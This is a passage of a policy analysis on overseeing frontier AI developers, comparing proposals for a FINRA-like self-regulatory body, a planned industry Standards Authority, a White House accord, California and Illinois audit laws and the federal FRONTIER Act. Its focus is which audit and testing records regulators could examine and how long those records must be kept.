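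The other two frameworks relied more on the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a June framework, apparently OpenAI's, that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to evaluate each frontier model before its release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Anthropic proposed that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and be accountable to the government.

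Under OpenAI's approach, the government would hold its own test results, so it wouldn't need access to those held by a private body. The access problem arises mainly under Google's approach, which puts a private body between the developers and the government.

Events that summer made a formal system more attractive to both developers and the government. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, but Thomas thought that by July neither side believed this approach was working.

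That month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded, federally supervised body to test the most powerful AI systems before the public could use them. He said the funding needed to be "substantial" to attract technical experts and pay for large-scale testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He wanted the body to be working by the end of the year.

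Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) says the regulator would vet the safety of models with input from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three experts and dated July 23, says the industry and the administration could soon agree on something like FINRA.

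The proposals generally called for a body to set standards that models must meet before release, but they were much less developed on enforcement. Thomas found that they didn't describe who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer broke a rule or contested a decision. Federal supervision implies that an agency would see some of the body's records. The statute would determine how many records the agency saw and whether it could copy them.

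The Treasury's choice of the SEC could have allowed examination reports on an AI testing body to be kept secret. The SEC's power to examine "all records" covers bodies under the securities laws, so Congress would probably have had to extend it to AI. If Congress had done this by placing the new body under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC could probably have withheld its reports on that body under the exemption that protects its reports on FINRA. The AI testing body would then have counted as a financial institution, like the football league in the D.C. Circuit's example.

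### Thomas's July design

Thomas published his second article on July 30, when several versions of a FINRA for AI were under discussion. It describes the relationship between the body and the government in far more detail than his first. Under its proposal, the supervising agency could "examine and sanction the SRO itself".

The SRO's rules would bind any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of total arithmetic. Only a handful of models on the market passed that threshold in July. The supervisor would set the threshold because the SRO's existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. The supervisor would eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them. The supervisor would write separate rules for companies that deploy open-weight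 models, which anyone can download and run.

The supervisor would have to approve every new rule, as the private nondelegation doctrine requires. The supervisor could also ask the SRO to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas combined FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to amend one. He expected the threat of a government rule to make the SRO act, since the industry would rather write its own.

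Thomas proposed a similar arrangement for enforcement. The SRO's staff would audit how developers choose their data, train their models and monitor them after release. Models that a developer uses only internally would also have to pass safety tests. Most disputes would end in a settlement. In the others, a developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The SRO would have a legal duty to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for neglecting that duty or take action against a developer directly. He expected the supervisor to save its limited staff for the worst violations, such as those that justify suspending a released model.

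This gives the supervisor a reason to examine the SRO, but the article doesn't say what an examination would cover. It doesn't list the records the supervisor could open, set a period for keeping them, or say whether the public could request them. It also doesn't say what penalties the SRO would face.

The last omission matters because Thomas rules out one of the SEC's more usable penalties, which is removing a FINRA director who fails without justification to enforce the rules. Under his proposal, only the SRO's board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. He wants to keep the board independent of politics now that the president can dismiss the heads of supervising agencies. Horse racing's HISA has the same protection, and the Fifth Circuit counted it against HISA when it ruled that the FTC had too little control.

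Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each new independent member would need the support of both groups. The article first lists confirming the board as one of the supervisor's functions, but later gives the supervisor only a veto over candidates. The supervisor could also refuse to approve the SRO's budget. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the budget, which would reduce the SRO's dependence on any one developer.

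Without the power to dismiss directors, the supervisor's main threat would be to do the SRO's work itself, which would be a weak threat if the agency lacked the staff to do it. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI because CAISI has the technical expertise and the SEC lacks both that expertise and the security clearances needed to evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats. But CAISI's director resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

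Thomas's protections against political interference have a further gap. He would limit the subjects on which the supervisor can edit the SRO's rules, and would make it give reasons for its edits and face review in court. He proposes no such limits on examinations, though an administration that wanted to damage a particular developer would probably find that developer's test results more useful than the power to amend a rule. The British regulations that make the FCA explain why it wants a document would be a reasonable model for special requests, if not for routine inspections.

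He also suggests a temporary arrangement that would give the government clearer access than his permanent one. Until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers to set up an early version of the SRO. CAISI would approve its testing guidelines, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that followed them. If this were a section 708 agreement like the one for medical supplies, the developers would have to let officials inspect and copy the records of their joint work. Congress could easily include that requirement in the permanent statute.

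### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Neither Congress nor the president created the federally supervised body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The industry was also divided. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, advised President Trump against a standards body.

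Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. On September 24, The Information reported that the companies planned to launch the body without government oversight.

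The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and have considered several well-known people to run it. Stan says the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said what it could do to a developer that broke the standards.

Even without a statute, the Authority's certificates might give it some power over auditors, since an auditor without one would lose business if developers hired only certified auditors. It would have less power over developers, because a developer that disliked a standard could leave and keep selling its models unless customers or insurers insisted on membership. A federal agency that wanted the Authority's records could only ask for them or use compulsory process, as with any voluntary association.

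The Authority doesn't appear to have opened by early December 2026, despite some claims online that it launched in October. An Axios article of December 2, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reviewed events since Amodei's September essay. It mentioned a voluntary accord at the White House but no launch of a standards body, and found "no new laws, no real enforcement".

Trump signed that accord on September 29 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement is not legally binding, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards,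 which is part of the work the Authority would do.

Under the accord, auditors report their findings to the company's own board. Nobody is required to send them to the government, even though the president signed the accord. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC might punish a company that broke its public promise. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that falsely claimed to follow the Authority's standards, but the FTC would first need some sign that the claim was false.

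The companies met administration officials again on December 3. They agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). These commitments concern each company's own controls and don't create the Authority.

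The table compares the two versions of Thomas's plan with the two voluntary arrangements.

| | Thomas, April | Thomas, July | Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | AI companies above a size threshold | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Nobody | Nobody; six companies signed |
| Who approves the rules? | A new federal agency | A supervisor built around CAISI | The Authority itself | Each company sets its own controls |
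| Who may examine the body? | Not stated | The supervisor | No agency has a special right | There is no central body |
| Which records are open? | Not stated | Not stated | None by right | None by right |
| What happens if the body fails? | The agency may act against the developer | The supervisor may punish the body, write the rule or act against the developer | Nothing specified | No penalty in the accord |

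### An examination clause for the Authority

Suppose Congress gave a supervisor the same rights over the Authority that the SEC has over FINRA. The Authority would have to keep for five years every document it made or received, and the supervisor's staff could examine any of them at any time. In March the Authority tests an unreleased model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and clears it, and the developer releases it in April. In June criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers. The supervisor wants to know whether the Authority should have failed the model.

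Its examiners would probably begin with the test protocol, which sets out the tasks, the scoring and the pass mark. They would also need the earlier drafts, to check whether the Authority had lowered the pass mark shortly before the test. A leaked protocol would let a developer train its next model to pass, and a protocol for biological tests might itself contain dangerous information. Trade secrets would be a smaller problem here, unless a developer had contributed one of its in-house tests. The examiners could read the drafts at the Authority's office and copy only the pages they needed as evidence.

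The raw results would be harder to handle because they would include the commands the model tried and any attack that worked, so a leaked copy could help someone attack a real system. A competitor could also use results for an unreleased model to learn what its developer was about to sell. But without the raw results, the examiners would have to accept the Authority's summary, as FERC once had to accept NERC's. The Authority might report that the model failed 19 of 20 tasks without mentioning that it came within one command of completing several of them.

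Examiners could read the results on the Authority's computers without taking copies, as NRC inspectors can with INPO's reports, so that there was no government copy for the public to request. But they would then find it harder to notice if someone had altered the results, as happened with the minutes at FINRA's Kansas City office. To help them detect changes, the Authority could send the supervisor a digital fingerprint of each results file on the day of the test. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The examiners could recalculate it in June to check that they were reading the March version. They still wouldn't know about a test that the Authority had never recorded.

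The Authority's incident reports might show that a customer had warned it in May about a similar attack. If so, the date of the report would matter as much as its contents. The report could describe a weakness that the developer hadn't repaired, and would probably identify the customer. The public could reasonably wait to see it until the repair was finished, but the supervisor would need it sooner because other developers' models might have the same weakness. Developers would also worry that plaintiffs could use the reports in court, so the statute would need to specify whether the supervisor could share them.

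Minutes raise fewer security problems, and they would show who had asked for the lower pass mark and whether anyone had objected. But the people at the meetings would work for competing companies, so the minutes might also record release dates or business plans that would interest antitrust lawyers. The companies' own lawyers might therefore keep the minutes as short as possible. A duty to preserve documents doesn't help much if the documents contain little, so Congress might also have to require minutes that record each proposal and vote, or require an official to attend the meetings, as section 708 does.

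The last records are the auditors' files. If an auditor certified by the Authority had approved the developer's safeguards, the examiners would want to know how carefully the auditor had checked them. The Authority might have only the final report, while the auditor kept the interview notes and test data. A clause covering documents the Authority "makes or receives" wouldn't include those notes or data. The Authority could make access to them a condition of certification, though an auditor that worked for several developers would need to keep each one's secrets separate.

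Developers would resist some of this even if they had nothing to hide. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, and OpenAI made the same promise. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but giving them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A developer that won't show everything to evaluators it invited is unlikely to willingly send the same material to a body that its competitors help run.

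Access to trade secrets by competitors may be a bigger danger than access by the government. Under Thomas's design, developers would lend employees to the committees that draft the rules, and those employees would later return to competing companies. The body could keep them away from raw results and leave the testing to permanent staff, as he proposes. The examiners would also need stricter vetting because the most sensitive cyber and biological tests would require security clearances. Foreign nationals can't get these, so this requirement would exclude some of the people best qualified to understand the results.

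### Capture and smaller rivals

The most common criticism of the plans is that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In remarks quoted by CNA, he argued that people disagree about who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect, not about whether guardrails are needed.

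David Sacks made a similar objection to the legislation Amodei proposed in November. He called risk assessments, audits and similar requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they didn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies the argument to the White House accord, which says its measures may one day make sense as law. If Congress made them law, the six companies that signed the accord would already comply, while competitors would have to build the same teams and committees from nothing.

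Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance wouldn't keep out many companies that could otherwise afford to compete. This is convincing for developers above his threshold, but less so for the small businesses that Sacks had in mind, because under the July design American companies that deploy foreign open-weight models must pay for safety testing. As a partial remedy, Thomas proposes a public registry of approved models, tested at public expense, so that each business wouldn't have to repeat the tests.

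His proposal better answers Gomez's question about who writes the rules. Independent members would have a majority on the board. Developers would elect the industry members, so no company would have a permanent seat once the membership grew. Startups that trained models above the threshold could vote, and companies that the rules might affect later could comment before they took effect. The Standards Authority has announced none of these protections. A smaller competitor that suspects the three founders of setting a pass mark to exclude it could complain to an antitrust agency, but it couldn't ask a supervisor to read the minutes.

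Even a well-designed board might be too lenient, since its members would be regulating companies they knew well. Thomas expects competition to help, because a developer gains when the body enforces a rule that its rivals find expensive. Competition had the opposite effect on the British accountancy bodies, many of which feared that strict enforcement would drive members away. Compulsory membership in a single body would remove that fear, but a few large developers could still agree not to press for enforcement against one another. If every member took part, such an agreement would be harder to detect among a dozen members than among thousands.

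### Private standards in place of public law

Some critics object even to strict private rules. Senator Bernie Sanders told an AI safety event in Washington that the world needed "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that a private standards body would displace public law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. A Los Angeles Times columnist, in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), thinks the industry welcomes only regulation it has designed itself.

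Not all the developers claim that private standards are enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. thezvi quotes him saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei thinks that federal law should generally let states go further, and that a company that follows federal law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

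Thomas answers that a supervised SRO is a way of making public law. Developers already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and his plan would replace some of that with published proposals, public comment and a government decision. He accepts that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages, including industry funding and freedom from ordinary salary limits, but says it has never done so. He also doubts that Congress would let an agency pay civil servants the roughly $1 million a year that skilled AI engineers can earn.

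His argument is weaker for an industry this small. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier developers and suggested that a government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new system of private assessors. An agency would need a few dozen very good staff to examine five companies, not the thousands FINRA has. Congress might find it easier to exempt those staff from the pay rules than to create a private regulator and a supervisor for it. The government would also have the test results from the start.

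None of these replies supports a body without government oversight, the only kind the three companies are reportedly building. Its supporters can fairly say that it could start testing while Congress debates, and that a law might later put it under a supervisor. Thomas expects the companies that join early to set norms that persist after the government formally recognizes the body. Its recordkeeping practices would probably persist too. The Authority could adopt a five-year retention rule for its documents on the day it opens, without waiting for a statute. If it doesn't, a future examiner may find no evidence of how the founders chose their first standards.

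## Licensed AI auditors and the records that states and Congress would open

A government can license several private auditors instead of having one industry body police AI developers. Developers hire the auditors, and officials supervise them. An auditor licensed or recognized for this work by a government is called an independent verification organization (IVO). Its most revealing records are its working papers, the interview notes, test data and calculations behind a report. The industry's planned standards body is also meant to certify auditors, but a government license could require auditors to let officials read those papers.

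California and Illinois both passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further than either.

### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for audits

Dean Ball proposed an early design in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He was then a fellow at Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent verification of AI. He drew heavily on an earlier paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, about competing private regulators.

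Under Ball's plan, a legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies. Each body writes its own safety and security standards and annually audits the developers that choose to sign up. A developer that meets the standards gets a "safe harbor" from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when somebody else misuses its model. The safe harbor doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, and a developer loses it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

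Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, and the victims sue the developer for failing to prevent it. A developer certified by the private body could get the claim dismissed. If the body had withdrawn the certificate before the fraud, the developer could still sell the chatbot, but it would have to defend the case. The body can therefore ask for records the developer would rather keep private. How much it can demand depends on how much the developer expects to lose in court. A company that expects misuse claims to cost it $200 million a year will put up with a lot of questions, but one whose lawyers expect to win every case can refuse and leave the scheme.

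Developers could also choose the most lenient body, and many British accountancy bodies were lenient because they feared losing members. Under Ball's remedy, if the commission revokes a private body's license for negligence, every developer that body certified loses its safe harbor, including those that did nothing wrong. He expects this to keep developers away from bodies with a reputation for being lax.

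The remedy works only if developers can tell which body is lax, but they can't read one another's audit files. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a body's license if that would expose several innocent companies to lawsuits because of one guilty company, much as the SEC would hesitate to revoke FINRA's registration. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct.

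He would give the commission power to investigate both the private bodies and the developers they certify, but he doesn't specify which records it could open or how long anyone must keep them. Because he would also deny the commission broad power to make rules, a legislature that adopted the plan would have to put those details in the statute.

### What California kept

Fathom was behind California's SB 813, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records, but legislators replaced its contents with a plan much like Ball's, in which the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. In that draft, certification was an affirmative defense, so a developer that proved its model was certified could defeat a claim for injury or property damage. The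 next draft gave a certified developer only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut.

The final law contains neither. Under the enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer might still hire an IVO to impress a jury or a customer, but the law doesn't require it to. An IVO in California will therefore have much less leverage over developers than Ball intended.

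SB 813 now mainly sets out a procedure for recognizing auditors. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. In developing those procedures, the agency must consider six kinds of fault, including conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations, lapses in cybersecurity and "failure to maintain adequate documentation". The documentation provision is the closest SB 813 comes to regulating working papers, but the law doesn't define adequate documentation or give the agency a right to read it.

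Each IVO sends an annual report to the agency and the legislature. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes in its funding and governance, but it needn't contain a finding about any developer. The IVO can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the redacted information for five years but has no duty to show it to anyone. The agency might be able to get access by making it a condition of designation, since the law lets the agency set the application requirements.

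### California's registry of auditors

California enacted a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day in September 2026. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state registry may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, along with "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results", which describes working papers fairly well.

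The Government Operations Agency can ask for those papers only after somebody reports the auditor for breaking the law. It may then investigate and "obtain information reasonably necessary" to decide whether the auditor did so. The agency could therefore check whether an auditor ran the tests described in a report, but it couldn't use this power just to find out whether a developer's model is dangerous.

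Somebody therefore has to complain first, and few people will know enough to do so. Audit reports go to the client, and the law doesn't require either party to publish them. The most likely source of a complaint is an employee of the auditor, and AB 1405 bars auditors from preventing employees from reporting misconduct or punishing them for it. In FINRA's Kansas City case, a whistleblower exposed altered minutes that SEC inspectors had missed, which suggests that this protection may be more useful than the power to investigate.

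If a complaint concerns a licensed accountant in good standing, the California Board of Accountancy investigates under its existing powers and reports its findings to the agency that runs the registry. The agency may therefore never see a large accounting firm's working papers.

Legislators also loosened the rules on auditors' independence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyzed an early version of the bill that would have had auditors enroll with the state. The early drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit, so they can begin negotiating as soon as they finish. The drafts also restricted disclosure of confidential information. The enacted law has no equivalent clause, so developers will presumably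 protect their secrets by contract.

The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation, after written notice and a chance to correct or contest it. Removal would be a serious penalty because an unregistered auditor can't lawfully sell this kind of audit. The agency can also refer the case to the state attorney general.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

California regulates AI auditors but creates little work for them. Illinois will create more through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, and it requires a large AI developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier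 AI* calls it the first US law to require such audits. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits start in 2028.

In most other respects, the Illinois act follows earlier California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Those laws require developers to describe their own safety practices. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois act as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

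The act sets rules for access to the audit results, how long they must be kept and what is made public, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It exempts certain information from the state's Freedom of Information Act, protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties for violations, but doesn't let private citizens sue under it.

An auditor hired under the Illinois act may not have to follow California's ten-year rule. AB 1405 has auditors list the California laws they work under, so "state law" in that statute probably means California law. A single audit could serve both states, but an auditor with only Illinois work might never join the California registry.

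### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill combines mandatory audits with government licenses. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) separates developers by size.

A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed the plan. The auditor doesn't need a license. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan is good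 enough.

For example, a developer's plan might call for 50 test questions about biological weapons before each release. The compliance auditor would be satisfied if the developer asked all 50, but the IVO might object that the questions were too easy, because its task is to decide whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

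The sponsors had circulated a broader draft in June. It would have required every large developer to hire an IVO licensed by the director of CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted an industry complaint about that draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The introduced bill limits the IVO requirement to very large developers and puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing IVOs.

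### Officials' access to federal working papers

The IVO and the developer must both give the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General "access to the unredacted assessment report and supporting materials upon request". Officials don't have to suspect wrongdoing or issue a subpoena. Both must also keep the reports and supporting materials for at least five years. No other AI law or bill discussed here comes as close to the SEC's right to request FINRA's documents.

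It is still narrower than the SEC's right to examine "all records". An email in which an IVO's manager tells staff to go easy on a client doesn't obviously support a report, so the IVO could argue that it needn't produce the email. The Under Secretary can also test the IVO's work by ordering an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" its findings. This resembles how the SEC checks FINRA's file on a broker against the SEC's own inspection.

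A developer that denies its IVO access to records can owe up to $1 million a day, but the bill's list of violations that carry this penalty omits the duties to keep supporting materials and to show them to officials. The drafters may have cited the wrong subsection, because the list includes one that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and gives developers nothing to violate. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to comply, and an IVO that refused access would lose its license.

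The access rules for ordinary compliance audits are much weaker. A developer may restrict the auditor's "note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", so the auditor might leave with hardly any working papers. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but neither the developer nor the auditor has to keep the working papers behind it. One clause gives officials a redacted report on request, but another requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Congress would need to clarify which version officials get.

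Licensed IVOs have a stronger position inside the company because a developer can impose only reasonable security rules on them, and those rules must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the rules materially limit an IVO's work, its report must describe the limits.

Within 30 days of receiving an IVO's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets, personal details and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge a redaction they think is too broad, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to rule on it.

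The public can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get the rest from the Under Secretary, because the bill exempts the reports and the supporting materials. The exemption doesn't mention copies held by the Attorney General, so to withhold those, the Justice Department would probably have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information, which the Supreme Court broadened in *Argus Leader*.

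| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire the auditor? | Nobody | Nobody | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Who may demand working papers? | Nobody by right | State agency, after a complaint; the accountancy board handles accountants | Nobody by right | Under Secretary and Attorney General |
| How long must records last? | Five years for redacted information | Ten years | Deployment plus five years, for the report only | At least five years |
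| What reaches the public? | Designation criteria | Registration details | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
| How does an auditor lose its status? | Under procedures due by 2028 | Removal after notice and a chance to respond | It has no license | Revocation on any of six grounds |

### Losing a federal license

The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when an IVO must lose its license. The six grounds include misleading the government about its methods, losing its independence from the AI industry and using methods that new technology has made obsolete.

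An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out not to meet the bill's safety standard. It can keep the license by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. Its working papers would be its main evidence, so it would have good reason to keep them carefully, but also to report every weakness it can imagine. An official who receives 80 recommendations may not notice the three that matter, so the Under Secretary's rules should probably make IVOs rank their recommendations.

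The FRONTIER Act gives legal protection to the auditor, whereas Ball gave it to the developer. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. There is a reasonable case for this protection, since a small auditing firm could hardly pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work without it. But a merely careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its license, and the Under Secretary can't detect carelessness without reading the working papers.

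Revoking an IVO's license may be hard because the market is so small. There are only about five frontier developers to audit. An IVO with two of them as clients could lose half its income by offending one, and if the government revoked that IVO's license, both clients would need a replacement quickly. An IVO must show that it is independent of the industry to get a license, but developers still choose which licensed IVO to hire. The bill would require the GAO to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

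Fathom supports the bill because competing verifiers can improve their methods and the government can revoke a verifier's license if its work fails. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into a statute. Both are right that a fixed test would soon be out of date. But neither better methods nor the government's power to revoke licenses guarantees that an auditor will be strict with a client it wants to keep.

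### Auditors under the White House Accord

Under the White House Accord, outside auditors report their findings to each company's board. The Accord gives no agency a right to read the reports or the working papers and sets no period for keeping them.

The accord may still affect which records a government can find later. The companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026, so those auditors could be producing working papers well before any IVO has a federal license. If the auditors' contracts required them to keep those papers for five years, a law passed in that time could still give the government access to them.

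California might gain access to some of these papers from 2029. The state's existing frontier AI law requires large developers to comply with their published safety plans. If an accord audit tests controls that a developer needs to follow its plan, AB 1405 would arguably apply to the audit. The auditor would then have to register, keep its papers for ten years and answer the agency's questions after a complaint.

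### Records after the event

An audit file usually describes what a developer has already done. Ball pointed out in 2025 that developers update their models almost weekly. An IVO that reported every six months, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act allows, might describe a model that its developer had since changed about 25 times. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, even a complete set of months-old working papers would do little to make up for the harm.

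The bill partly answers this objection. An IVO has to monitor the developer between reports. If it decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must tell the Under Secretary within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. But the licensing section doesn't require a developer to get the IVO's approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the IVO had looked at it.

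Officials can also use old records to compare what an independent verification organization (IVO) knew with what it later reported, and revoke its license if it left something out. Revoking the license won't undo the harm, but an IVO that expects the comparison has a reason to report honestly.

### Findings without repairs

A developer may also fail to fix a serious fault that an audit identifies. AB 1405 requires an auditor to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency, but it does not require the client to take them.

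The FRONTIER Act puts more pressure on developers. When an IVO recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about it. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary. A developer that planned to do very little would have to send the government its own auditor's signed opinion that the plan was inadequate.

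The licensing section still does not generally require the developer to make the correction. The Secretary can use emergency powers only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and a serious weakness may not meet that standard. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action", so whether the developer must fix such a weakness could depend on who holds that office. Congress could settle the matter by setting a deadline for repairs and letting the developer appeal.

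Letting the IVO order the repair itself would be constitutionally risky, because a private auditor would then be exercising government authority over a company. The Fifth Circuit struck down HISA's enforcement powers because the FTC couldn't control them. Having the IVO recommend a repair and an official order it is much easier to defend, and it puts the responsibility on someone the president can dismiss.

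### The bill after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House sent it to two committees on the day they introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That was still its last recorded step in September, and Congress had passed no new AI law by early December. The bill will almost certainly expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, as all unpassed bills do, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

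Support from both parties should help, since neither would have to adopt the other's bill. The White House is a bigger obstacle. David Sacks's objection that audits and similar requirements favor large companies could also apply to this bill. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds address much of that concern, because companies that spend less than $1 billion on AI would not need an audit.

The states may object too. The bill would override state laws that impose new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Illinois would probably lose its mandatory audit. AB 1405 might survive because its duties fall on auditors. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, presents uniform national rules as an advantage in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

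Even if the next Congress passed the same text quickly, the law would take a long time to produce any records. If it were enacted on March 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO got its license in January 2028, the very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

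## The Federal Trade Commission's demands and the records of AI evaluators

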